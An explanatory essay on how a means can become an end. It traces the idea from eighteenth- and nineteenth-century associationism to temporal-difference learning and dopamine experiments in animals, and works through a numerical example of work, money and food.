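# Cached values in reinforcement learning and how means become ends

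## What does it mean for a means to become an end?

Money is the usual example of something people want for the sake of something else. They want it to buy things like food and coats. Yet some people keep accumulating money long after they have stopped planning to spend it, and they seem to enjoy simply having it. Philosophers describe this change as a means becoming an end.

Reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and computer programs learn from rewards by trial and error, may explain how a means becomes an end. A learner can store a single number for each situation, an estimate of how much reward usually follows, without recording what the reward was. These stored values could be the mechanism missing from an old philosophical account that traced the love of money to the association of ideas. Whether a stored value ever makes something a true end is disputed.

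### Means, ends and a test

An end is something wanted for itself, and a means is something wanted because it leads to something else. Writers on artificial intelligence often call ends "terminal goals" or "final goals" and means "instrumental goals". The same thing can be both. For example, a person may cook because they need dinner and also because they enjoy cooking.

People use the word "want" for both means and ends. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who wants to save their sick sister's life and wants to give her penicillin. They want to give her penicillin only because they think it will save her. If they came to believe it would kill her, they would no longer want to give it to her, but they would want to save her life just as much.

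We can therefore test whether a means has become an end by taking away what it is for and seeing whether anyone still seeks it. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who wants chocolate pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket, which they know sells it. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the person takes the keys back out. The keys were a means, since the person wanted them only as long as they believed the keys would lead to chocolate.

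The later experiments run the test in two ways. One is to break the link between the means and the end, as the earthquake does, so that the person still wants chocolate but the keys no longer lead to any. The other is to make the end undesirable, for instance by letting the person eat chocolate until the thought of more is sickening. In either case, the person should stop wanting something that was purely a means.

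The test can mislead in both directions. People may give up something they value as an end because a larger loss outweighs it. Yudkowsky imagines that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The speaker would then withhold the penicillin and weep, but the sister's life would still have been an end. People may also keep pursuing something that is only a means. A person who has not heard the radio will set off for the supermarket out of ignorance, not a love of driving. A hoarder with no plans to spend may be keeping money in case of some disaster that no observer has thought of, which is one reason why money, though a famous example, is a rather poor test case.

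### The explanation by association

The idea that a means can turn into an end by association goes back at least to John Gay, who taught briefly at Cambridge and spent most of his life as a country pastor (Schneewind, 2012, *John Gay*). His dissertation on virtue was published anonymously in 1731 as a preface to another man's book. It addressed a problem raised by John Locke's denial that people are born with any ideas, including moral ones. If Locke was right, it was hard to see why people immediately approve of a good deed, even when they can give no reason and stand to gain nothing from it. Gay wanted to explain this without the inborn "moral sense" that others had proposed.

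According to Gay, quoted in the Victorian Web's *Utilitarianism as Part of the English Moral Philosophical Tradition*, people first notice that certain things promote their happiness, and so attach pleasure to them. After enough of this, the thing and the pleasure come to mind together, without the reasoning that first joined them. His example was money. People first want it for what it buys, then connect it directly with happiness, and finally "content themselves with the fantastical pleasure of having it". They once pursued money as a means, but it has become what Gay called "a real end".

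Gay wrote that the connection stays in the mind "though it has long since ceased between the things themselves." Elsewhere in the dissertation he allowed that people may have forgotten what first made the connection, or that it may no longer exist. He claims that the attachment survives both when people forget why money is good and when money is no longer good for anything. These cases differ because forgetting the reason does no harm if the reason still holds.

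According to *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* (Lustila, 2018), Gay explained benevolence by the same process as the miser's hoarding. He thought people come to care about the happiness of others by associating it with their own. On this view, the process is how a creature that starts out wanting only its own happiness comes to want anything else.

David Hartley, an English physician, made the idea into a general theory of the mind in *Observations on Man* (1749). His preface, which also opens Joseph Priestley's later edition, *Hartley's Theory of the Human Mind*, credits Gay. About eighteen years earlier, Hartley had heard that Gay thought all our "intellectual pleasures and pains" could be derived from association. By intellectual pleasures Hartley meant those beyond bare sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* lists six kinds: imagination, ambition,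 self-interest, sympathy, the moral sense and "theopathy", or feeling towards God. The love of money falls under self-interest, so Hartley thought people acquire it too.

Hartley also proposed a physical mechanism for association. Later associationists such as James Mill started with ideas already in the mind and asked how they become linked, whereas Hartley, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, started with the nerves. He supposed that nerves vibrate on a tiny scale, that their vibrations change in frequency and strength, and that they pass these changes on to other nerves, so that vibrations that occur together become linked. This was an early attempt at neuroscience, and Hartley thought that a creature with only the simplest sensations might develop every part of human intelligence this way.

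James Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, gave the argument its best-known form. His *Utilitarianism* (1863) maintains that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and chapter 4 addresses the difficulty that people also want other things, such as virtue, for their own sake. Mill replied that such things can become parts of happiness. Virtue is not originally part of the end, he argued, but it becomes part of happiness for people who love it disinterestedly, and they want it as such.

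Mill uses money as a supporting example. In itself, money is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and it is worth only what it will buy. But because people associate it with the things it buys, they come to want it intensely for itself. Money too can then be part of a person's happiness, rather than only a means to it.

Mill and Gay describe the same change but judge it differently. Gay's word "fantastical" suggests that the miser feels real pleasure but has lost track of whether the connection it rests on still holds. On Mill's account, nothing need have gone wrong, because the person's happiness now has one more part. Philosophers still disagree in roughly this way about what counts as an end.

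### What the associationists left out

All three writers say that pleasure passes from the end to the means, but none gives a usable rule for how it passes. Money leads to food, work leads to money, and the morning bus leads to work. None of the writers explains whether the bus becomes lovable too, how much less lovable it would be than the wages, or how many paydays this would take. Hartley's vibrations might explain why two ideas become linked, but not how much of the pleasure should cross from one to the other or how far back along a chain of causes it should travel.

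Association alone would also turn too many means into ends. Car keys come before pleasant outings about as reliably as money comes before pleasant purchases, yet people do not value their keys for their own sake. As Yudkowsky remarks, nobody opens car doors all day long. Association is present with both money and keys, so it cannot by itself explain why some means become ends and others do not.

The last gap concerns when the attachment should fail. Gay says that it outlasts the facts behind it, but presumably not forever and not in everyone. If a government cancels a banknote, most holders lose interest in it within the day. If experience can build an association, then more experience, of notes that buy nothing, ought to be able to undo it. Gay and his successors do not say how fast this happens or under what conditions. That makes their theory very hard to refute, because it can attribute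 a man's continued love of useless money to the old association and his throwing it away, presumably, to a new one.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes these points more exactly, using a handful of terms. A coin and a vending machine can illustrate all of them.

The theory divides behaviour into steps. At each step the learner's current situation is its *state*, such as standing in a railway station with a coin in hand. The learner then takes an *action*, such as putting the coin in the machine.

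In reinforcement learning, a *reward* is a number that the learner receives at a step and that its learning rule treats as good in itself. Eating the chocolate bar might bring a reward of one, whereas in everyday speech the bar itself would be the reward. The *reward function* is the rule that sets the reward for each state or outcome. In this example, it gives one for eating chocolate and zero for everything else, including holding a coin.

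The *value* of a state is the total future reward the learner can expect from it, with later rewards counted for less. Holding a coin beside a working machine has a high value, even though holding it brings no reward in itself. Holding the same coin an hour's walk from the machine has a lower value. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions in each state, such as "With a coin, go to the machine; without one, walk past."

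In these terms, the coin that Mill compared to a glittering pebble has no reward of its own, and all its value comes from what it buys. As a first approximation, reward identifies the ends and value identifies the means. This assumes that the learner wants the number in the reward function, and part of the later dispute is about whether it does.

### Two ways of choosing

A learner can get from values to actions in two ways, and the love of money looks quite different in each. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) introduces them with the example of the journey home from work.

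Most days a commuter takes the usual road without thinking about it. This is an example of *model-free* control, which means choosing by stored values or habits without working out consequences, and so without using an inner map of how one thing leads to another. The learner keeps what Kool and colleagues call cached values, numbers that it can look up and adjust a little after each experience. Looking up a number is quick and takes little computation, but it makes behavior rigid, because when the world changes the old numbers stay in place until new experience corrects them.

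One evening the commuter has promised to bring home toilet paper. The usual road does not pass a shop, so the commuter has to picture the streets and work out another route. This is *model-based* control, which means choosing an action by working out what each option would lead to. If a road is closed, the planner changes that one part of the map, and the value of every route that used the road changes too. Planning is more accurate but takes more time and effort.

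People do both, and Kool and colleagues describe an experiment that distinguishes the two. A player chooses between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other ship's planet. On either planet, the player chooses between two aliens for a chance of winning money. Suppose a ship flies to the other ship's planet and the player wins there. A model-free chooser picks the same ship again because it led to a win, while a planner picks the other ship because it usually flies to that planet. Real players show a mixture of the two patterns. In a version where players also had to hold numbers in memory on some trials, the signs of planning almost disappeared on those trials, but the model-free pattern remained.

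The distinction partly explains why Gay's miser and Yudkowsky's driver behave so differently. The driver is planning. Yudkowsky's idealised planner has only a list of how good each outcome is and a set of beliefs about which actions produce which outcomes. It works out the usefulness of car keys from those beliefs instead of storing it separately, so when the belief about the supermarket changes, the reason for wanting the keys goes too. Such a planner could not become a miser by Gay's route, because it has no separate attachment to money that could remain after the money lost its purpose.

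Yudkowsky grants that real minds take shortcuts. If one thing nearly always leads to another, it saves effort to treat the first as good and stop checking, provided one discards the cached value when the shortcut fails. But one has to notice the failure, and he doubts that people store the whole history of how they got their values. Without that history, they have nothing to check a cached value against.

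Suppose the vending machine is empty and a sign says so. A planner who reads the sign puts the coin away. A purely model-free learner still walks up to the machine, because it has stored a high value for doing so with a coin in hand and the sign does not change that value. An onlooker would see the same behavior from someone who wanted coins for themselves, so running the plain test once cannot distinguish wanting a thing for itself from having a stored value that experience has not yet corrected. Telling them apart requires knowing how such a value forms and what lowers it.

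## How does value spread from a reward to the things that lead to it?

A learner builds up a stored value through many small corrections. Whenever things turn out better or worse than it expected, it moves its estimate part of the way towards what happened. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a simple rule of this kind in 1972. Temporal-difference learning extends the idea to chains of events, such as working for money and then spending it on food.

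### Learning from surprise

Rescorla and Wagner wanted to explain a result called blocking, which Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate with rabbits in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. A rabbit hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye, and it soon learns to close its inner eyelid at the tone. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone and continues the puffs. The light now comes before every puff, yet the rabbit hardly responds to the light alone. Rabbits without the earlier tone training easily learn to respond to the light.

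Blocking is awkward for any theory in which two things become linked simply because they occur together. Rescorla and Wagner proposed that an animal learns only when it is surprised. On each trial, in their model, the strength of a signal changes by

α × (R − V)

where R is the size of the outcome, V is what all the signals present jointly predicted, and α is a fraction that sets the speed of learning. The tone already predicts the puff, so R − V is close to zero and the light gains almost nothing.

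The Rescorla–Wagner model treats a whole trial as one step, so it can't explain the love of money. In one of Pavlov's experiments, an assistant first taught a dog to salivate to a metronome that predicted food. He then showed the dog a black square followed by the metronome, with no food. After ten of these pairings, the dog salivated at the square. The reward R was zero on all ten trials, so under the Rescorla–Wagner rule the square could not have gained strength. The square must have gained its strength from the metronome, much as work might gain value from money.

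### The temporal-difference rule

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed temporal-difference learning, which can handle such chains. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance on Monday that it will rain on Saturday, and raises it to 75 per cent on Tuesday. A temporal-difference learner would, on Tuesday, raise its forecast for days like Monday towards 75 per cent. The more obvious method is to wait until Saturday and compare both forecasts with the weather.

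The same method can predict a total that builds up over time, such as future reward. The rule then has two lines:

prediction error = reward + γ × value of next state − value of current state

new value of current state = old value + α × prediction error

In the textbook's symbols, the error is δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S), and the update is V(S) ← V(S) + αδ. S is the state the learner has just left, and S′ is the one it has reached. R is the reward it received on the way, and V is the stored value of a state. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each further step of delay. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of the error the learner corrects each time. If γ is 0, the error becomes R − V(S), and the update is essentially the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

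The rule follows from the definition of value, which in symbols is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Factoring γ out of every term after the first gives R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …). The expression in brackets is the total future reward from the next state, so the true value of a state equals, on average, the next reward plus γ times the true value of the next state. If the stored values are correct, the errors average to zero. Otherwise, the error measures the mismatch, and the update removes a fraction of it.

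When a program learns each guess from a later one, something has to tie the guesses to actual results. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its score for each position towards the score of the position that followed, but it never set the score of a finished game by whether the game was won or lost. A program that gave every position the same score would therefore have had no errors to correct. Samuel added a fixed term for being ahead in pieces, but Sutton points out that the adjustable terms could cancel it. He suggests this may be why the program sometimes got worse as it played against itself.

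In the full rule, the reward term ties the stored values to the rewards the learner actually receives. Sutton and Barto report a proof that, for a learner with a fixed policy and a separate stored value for each state, these values converge on average to the correct ones if the step size α is small enough. So a cached value is a sound estimate as long as the world stays the same.

### Work, money and food

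Suppose a learner works, receives money and spends it on food. Eating the food brings the only reward, 10, and ends the round. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the learning rate α be 0.5, and let the stored values of work and money both start at 0. The learner is paid before it goes shopping, so in each round it updates the value of work before the value of money.

In the first round, the learner reaches money, which so far has a value of 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the value of work stays at 0. Then the learner eats. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and adding half of that raises the value of money to 5.

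In the second round, reaching money gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the value of work to 2.25. Eating gives an error of 10 − 5 = 5, which raises the value of money to 7.5. Later rounds repeat the same calculation with the updated values.

| Round | Error on reaching money | New value of work | Error on eating food | New value of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
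| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 6.19 | 1.25 | 9.38 |
| In the long run | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The value of money approaches the full 10 because the food comes on the next step, and the rule discounts only rewards that come later than that. Work is one step further back, so its value approaches 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The rule also lets us calculate the value of the bus to work, which the associationists could not do. With these settings, the bus first gains value in the third round, when it rises to about 1, and eventually settles at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Value moves back one link per round and shrinks by a tenth at each link.

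That is slow for a long chain. Sutton notes that a learner could update every state in a single pass by starting from the last one, but it would have to remember the sequence and wait for the end. As a compromise, each state can leave a fading trace, so that one surprise also adjusts the states visited a little earlier. A setting called λ (lambda) controls how slowly the trace fades. At 0 only the latest state changes, as in the table, and at 1 the method amounts to waiting for the final outcome.

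Sutton compared these settings on a simple task in which a marker moved left or right at random along a row of five positions until it fell off one end. The learner had to predict the chance that it would fall off the right end. He gave each version 100 training sets of ten walks. When the learner saw each set once, a λ of about 0.3 gave the most accurate predictions, and waiting for the outcome gave the least accurate.

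An estimate can be a better guide to learning than an actual outcome. Sutton explains this with a board game. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to one that long experience has shown to be lost nine times in ten, but this time the player happens to win. Someone who learns only from outcomes will conclude that the unfamiliar position is good. A temporal-difference learner will rate it as bad, which is probably right, because the known position's estimated value is based on many games and the win was luck.

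The method can also mislead, because the learner stores one number for the familiar position however the player got there. If the player always won after reaching it from the unfamiliar position, that number would not reflect this.

### Why being paid strengthens working

The prediction error has two parts:

reward + (γ × value of next state − value of current state)

Sutton and Barto call the first part primary reinforcement and the part in brackets conditioned reinforcement. The step from work to money has no reward, so the whole error is conditioned reinforcement.

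In the second round that error was 4.5. A learner that had no stored value for money, but got an actual reward of 4.5 from being paid, would have the same error, and its value for work would rise by the same amount. A rise in stored value therefore counts in the calculation exactly as a reward does.

Money is a *conditioned reinforcer*, a once neutral thing that strengthens the actions that produce it because it has been paired with reward. Sutton and Barto use money as an example and say that its value comes solely from what having it predicts.

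The value of work can rise even in a round where no food arrives. Suppose the learner is paid in the third round but then finds the shop shut. By then, the value of work has already risen from 2.25 to 4.5. The missing food produces a separate error, which lowers the value of money.

However, only a *rise* in value strengthens an action, and a fully expected wage brings no rise. Once work has a stored value of 9 and money has one of 10, being paid gives an error of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. The learner keeps working, but being paid no longer strengthens its tendency to work. If it found the same money in the street, in a state with a stored value of 0, the error would be 9.

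Conditioned reinforcement also helps explain how animals learn when a reward is delayed. The American psychologist Clark Hull thought that an action leaves a trace in the animal that fades to almost nothing within 30 to 40 seconds. To account for learning over longer delays, he proposed in 1943 that conditioned reinforcement passes backwards from the goal. According to Sutton and Barto, animal experiments showed that longer delays impaired learning less when conditioned reinforcers could develop during the delay, for instance when a signal regularly occurred in that time. This supports the general idea that value passes backwards, but it doesn't show that the process follows the temporal-difference formula.

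### The actor and the critic

An agent needs a way to turn values into behaviour. One way is to store a value for each action in each state and usually choose the action with the highest value. Another is the *actor–critic* design, which has two separate parts. The actor holds the policy and chooses the actions, while the critic holds the values and computes the prediction error that trains both.

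Suppose that after three rounds the value of work is 4.5 and the value of money is 8.75. If the learner finishes its shift and is paid, the error is 0.9 × 8.75 − 4.5, or about 3.4, so the critic raises the value of work and the actor makes finishing the shift more likely next time. If the learner walks out unpaid, into a state with a value of 0, the error is −4.5, so the critic lowers the value of work and the actor makes walking out less likely.

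The textbook writes the actor's update as

θ ← θ + α_θ × δ × ∇ln π(A|S)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that make up the policy, α_θ is the actor's learning rate, and π(A|S) is the probability of taking action A in state S. The last term, a gradient, is the direction to change θ to make the action just taken more likely. The update moves θ in that direction when the error is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

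The critic uses the error to make its predictions more accurate, which shrinks future errors, while the actor uses the same error to favour actions that are followed by positive errors. In the network version that Sutton and Barto describe, the actor has no direct access to the reward and learns only from the critic's error, a signal that dopamine may carry in the brain.

A system can estimate values without conditioned reinforcement. After each round, a method called REINFORCE adds up the rewards received and strengthens or weakens the actions accordingly. One version subtracts an estimated value from that total, which makes learning less erratic. Sutton and Barto do not count this estimate as a critic, because the method never uses the estimated value of the next state in place of rewards still to come.

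When the shop is shut, the actor–critic learner, with work valued at 4.5 and money at 8.75, still strengthens working as soon as it is paid, because its prediction error is about 3.4. A REINFORCE learner with the same estimate for work waits for the outcome and receives no food. Its error is 0 − 4.5 = −4.5, so it weakens working. Money itself becomes a reinforcer only when the learner uses the stored value of having money in place of the food.

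### What a stored number saves and what it costs

Stored values reduce the computation needed to choose an action. A planner with two options at every step faces 1,024 possible sequences if it looks ten steps ahead, and more than a million if it looks twenty. Gershman, Markman and Otto point out in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* that this growth makes exhaustive search infeasible for both brains and modern computers. A model-free learner skips the search because learning has already incorporated the later steps into its stored values.

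Caching also saves memory. A learner with 1,000 states needs 1,000 stored values, whereas a record of how often each state leads to every other state could need a million entries.

A model-free learner needs more experience than a planner. Temporal-difference learning often makes better use of experience than waiting for final outcomes does, but it still wastes much of what a planner would use. Gershman and colleagues explain that it ignores which states lead to which and where the rewards are. The learner can update values only along paths it has taken.

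This kind of learner also never stores the reason for a value, unlike Gay's money-lovers, who had a reason and forgot it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe model-free values as "free-floating" because they can be detached from any particular outcome. The learner would have stored the same 10 for money if the money had bought coats.

If the food becomes worthless, eating it brings a reward of 0. A model-based chooser that knows this recalculates the value of money as 0, so the value of work also falls to 0. The chooser does not need to earn or spend anything first.

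After the food stops being rewarding, the model-free learner still has 10 stored for money and 9 for work. Eating the food somewhere else and getting no reward would not change either number, because money was not part of that sequence. When the learner goes to work and is paid, the error is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, the same as when the food was good. The 10 does not change until the learner spends the money on food and gets no reward from eating it.

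## Does the brain store value in this way?

The temporal-difference rule shows how a learner could come to value money without recording what money buys. Most of the evidence on whether brains use anything like this rule concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release. These neurons fire in a pattern that closely resembles the rule's prediction error.

An error signal could change a stored value, as in the example of work, money and food. But it could also teach an animal that one event follows another, or simply make it more likely to repeat what it has just done. The explanation of how means become ends depends on stored values, so evidence that dopamine signals surprise only partly supports it.

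### From the juice to the light

The case for stored values began with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared these recordings with the temporal-difference rule. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate at the moment the juice should have come.

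The formula gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the juice comes one step after the light. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so waiting for it has a value of about 0.

| Event | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | Burst |
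| Juice, after training | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | No change |
| Missing juice, after training | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | Drop |

Most of the neurons behaved alike, and they responded to a morsel of apple as they did to juice. This fits a signal that trains a single number, because their response reflected how good the reward was but not what the reward was. The neurons also fired at unfamiliar sights and sounds, usually for only a few presentations. The formula doesn't explain this without some addition, since a new light has never led to anything and so has no stored value.

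In the experiment, the juice came more than a second after the light, so the model also has to track elapsed time. Schultz and colleagues treated the light as a series of separate signals, one for each moment since it came on, and gave each signal its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that neuroscientists knew almost nothing about how the brain represents such intervals, and critics later attacked this part of the theory.

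### Switching dopamine on and off

Recordings can't show that the bursts cause learning. To test that, researchers use optogenetics, which controls chosen neurons with light. They give the neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and shine a laser on them through a thin fibre in the brain. Depending on the protein, the laser makes the neurons fire or silences them.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used blocking, the effect that led Rescorla and Wagner to their rule. Rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water. The experimenters then presented a light with the sound, and the sugar water came as before. Normally the sound would have blocked learning about the light, because it already predicted the sugar water. But the experimenters created an artificial surprise by stimulating dopamine neurons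 for one second, at 20 pulses a second, when the sugar water arrived.

When the light later came on alone, the stimulated rats spent more time at the sugar port on the first trial than rats stimulated at the wrong time or rats whose neurons didn't respond to the laser. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

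In a second experiment, plain water replaced the sugar water. Rats usually lose interest quickly when this happens, but those that received stimulation with the water kept coming to the port. The next day, without any stimulation, they still arrived sooner than the other rats, though they spent no more time there.

Silencing dopamine neurons can have the opposite effect. In *Does the Dopaminergic Error Signal Act Like a Cached-Value Prediction Error?*, Sharpe and Schoenbaum describe an experiment in which rats learned that each of two cues predicted three food pellets. The cues then appeared together and six pellets arrived, as the rats should have expected. In half the rats, the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons during the last three pellets. These rats later responded less to one of the cues, as though they had received less food than they expected.

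Stimulating dopamine neurons can make a cue attractive without any food. In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) presented rats with a light and a tone for seven seconds, and used a laser to stimulate their dopamine neurons for the last five. They repeated this 25 times per session. The rats soon began to move when the cue started, before the laser came on. Rats that received the cue and the laser at separate times did not.

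The rats' behaviour depended on which neurons the laser stimulated. The eight rats stimulated in the ventral tegmental area approached the light. Another eight, stimulated in the neighbouring substantia nigra, ran about vigorously, often in circles, but almost never approached it. So a cue can trigger energetic behaviour without becoming attractive, which is a reason not to treat every response to a cue as a sign that the animal values it.

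In a related group of rats, Saunders and colleagues both stimulated the neurons and measured their activity. The cue itself came to trigger a burst of activity, and activity dipped if the laser didn't follow. After one session of 25 cues without the laser, both the burst and the behaviour had fallen to about their first-day levels.

The important step for money is the passing of value from one cue to an earlier one, as from Pavlov's metronome to the black square. Silencing dopamine neurons at that step prevents the learning. In one experiment, sixteen rats learned that a light meant food. Two new sounds were then each followed by the light, but no food. After one sound, a laser silenced the rats' dopamine neurons as the light came on. After the other, it silenced them only later, between trials. When the sounds were played alone, the rats looked for food less during the first sound than during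 the second.

Another possible explanation was that the dopamine burst at the light was the rat's prediction of food, so silencing it removed the prediction and left nothing to pass back. Blocking can test this, because a cue that no longer predicts food should no longer block learning about a new cue. When dopamine was silenced at the light's onset, the light still blocked learning about a new sound. The burst therefore behaved like a prediction error rather than the prediction itself, as the temporal-difference rule requires.

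None of these experiments settles what the animals learned. Sharpe and Schoenbaum point out that Steinberg's rats might have gone to the port because the light had gained value or because it made them expect that particular sugar water, and the behaviour would look the same either way.

### Habits and plans

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain both caches values and plans. In this account, habits rely on cached values in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, while planning searches through a tree of possible consequences, using a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

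They also proposed a rule for which system controls behavior. Each system estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is, and the brain uses the more certain estimate. Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain because it learns more from each experience. But Daw and colleagues assumed that each further step of the planner's search adds some error, even after long practice, whereas looking up a cached value adds almost none.

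They simulated a rat that has to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray. With enough training, caching took over the lever press, but the planner still controlled the visit to the tray, which is only one step from the food. When the simulated rat had two actions that led to different foods, it had less experience of each, and the planner stayed in control of both.

This matched much of what experimenters had seen when they made a food unappealing after rats had learned to work for it. Heavily trained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, while moderately trained rats cut back. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum, even heavily trained rats cut back, and after damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, moderately trained rats kept pressing.

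If Daw and colleagues are right, a means should be most likely to become an end when it is well practised and several steps from the reward. Earning money fits that description better than eating does. However, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for unwanted food could have stored the action itself rather than its value, and the experiments that Daw and colleagues explain can't distinguish these possibilities.

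### Learning about things with no value

The main challenge to the cached-value account comes from sensory preconditioning. Suppose a rat hears a click followed by a tone, and neither has ever led to food. Later the tone comes with food, without the click. If the rat then hears the click alone, it goes to look for food.

A purely model-free learner couldn't do this. When the click and the tone were paired, the tone had a value of 0, so the click gained nothing. When the tone gained value, the click was absent, so its stored value stayed at 0. In Pavlov's experiment, by contrast, the metronome already predicted food when the black square was introduced. The rat must have learned that the tone follows the click and later combined that with what it knew about the tone.

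According to Sharpe and Schoenbaum, dopamine takes part in this kind of learning too. In one of the experiments they review, dopamine neurons fired at a cue that had never come with food, after the rats had learned that another cue paired with it predicted food. In another experiment, rats ate one of two foods freely before a test. Their dopamine response to the lever for that food changed before they had pressed the lever and tasted the food again. A cached value shouldn't change until the animal has gone through that sequence again.

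Defenders of the value account can reasonably reply that dopamine could still signal an error in value, with the predictions coming partly from a planner. In *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, Starkweather and Uchida describe evidence that when an animal is unsure what situation it is in, dopamine neurons compute errors using the probability of each possible situation. This signal uses far more knowledge than a simple table of stored values contains, but it still signals an error in value.

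This account less easily explains how dopamine could help an animal connect two things that both have no value. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, tested whether dopamine does this by adding undetected value. They measured value by whether rats would press a lever just to hear or see a cue.

In the first experiment, 16 rats learned that a light led to a tone. A new sound then accompanied the light. Ordinarily the rats would not learn to link the sound to the tone, because the light already predicted it. But in half the rats, a laser stimulated dopamine neurons as the tone began on eight trials. The tone later came with food. The stimulated rats then went to the food port when they heard the new sound, so they had linked it to the tone. They would press a lever to hear the tone, but they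 pressed no more for the new sound than for a comparison sound.

Both accounts predict more visits to the food port in that experiment, so the second experiment tested a case where their predictions differ. Rats that hear two cues together very often come to treat the pair as a unit, which weakens sensory preconditioning. Twelve pairings produced sensory preconditioning, but it faded after 48. If dopamine speeds up learning about the pair, stimulating it during 12 pairings should also weaken sensory preconditioning. If dopamine adds value, stimulation should strengthen it. Among 28 rats, the unstimulated half showed ordinary sensory preconditioning and the stimulated half did not.

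In the third experiment, one sound brought food only after a light, and another brought food only without the light. Stimulation helped rats learn these combinations. Each stimulated rat received stimulation 280 times shortly after the light. If dopamine adds to stored values, this should have made the light very valuable, but these rats pressed for the light no more than the others did.

The second experiment is the most persuasive, because extra dopamine reduced a response that extra value should have increased. The missing lever presses in the third experiment are weaker evidence, because each group had only six rats and a small effect would have been easy to miss.

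The rats that Saunders and colleagues trained found a dopamine-paired cue attractive, and Sharpe and colleagues regard such results as compatible with their own. In Sharpe's experiments, an outside event always began at the moment of stimulation, so the rats could learn to connect the earlier cue with that event. Saunders's rats received only the cue and the laser stimulation. What rats learn from dopamine may therefore depend on what else is happening.

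The strength of the stimulation also matters. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 pulses a second, which is near the natural rate for a prediction error, with an unnaturally fast 50. Six rats could press a lever for the slower stimulation and five for the faster. When every press delivered stimulation, both groups kept pressing. When it took five or ten presses on average, the rats on the faster stimulation kept pressing, but those on the slower stimulation largely gave up, although they still worked for sugar pellets.

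A cue paired with the slower stimulation also did not make rats press either lever more. The same stimulation still overcame blocking and taught other rats to expect a particular food. Millard and colleagues conclude that a natural burst teaches without itself being a reward. An old argument for the value account is that animals will work hard to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. This conclusion weakens that argument, because many of the studies behind it used very fast stimulation.

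*Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* (Wolff and Saunders, 2024) found that rats work steadily for laser stimulation alone, but much harder when their actions also produce a cue.

### Looking back from the reward

A more radical proposal is that dopamine doesn't signal a prediction error at all. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that animals learn mainly by looking backwards. When something important happens, such as food arriving, the animal searches its memory for what usually came before. If a cue comes before food more often than chance would explain, the animal treats it as a cause of the food.

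The two directions usually agree, since a cue that food reliably follows also tends to come before each delivery of food. They differ if extra food arrives without a cue, because food still follows every cue but a cue no longer precedes every delivery.

Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the theories predict different results, and measured dopamine release in mice. In the simplest, they gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. Dopamine release grew with experience. If it were a prediction error, it should have been largest at the start and then shrunk a little, because the first drops should have been the most surprising. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to discover that they liked sugar.

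Another test lengthened the delay between a sound and the sugar from three seconds to nine. A longer delay should reduce the value of the sound. The mice soon learned to wait, but their dopamine response to the sound didn't change noticeably.

The test most relevant to misers was extinction, in which the sugar stopped coming. The mice stopped licking at the sound, but their dopamine response to it remained well above zero long afterwards. This fits the backward-looking account, in which a mouse revises its view of what precedes sugar only when sugar arrives. In Saunders's rats, though, the cue response fell to its first-day level within a single session, perhaps partly because they had learned from a laser rather than real sugar.

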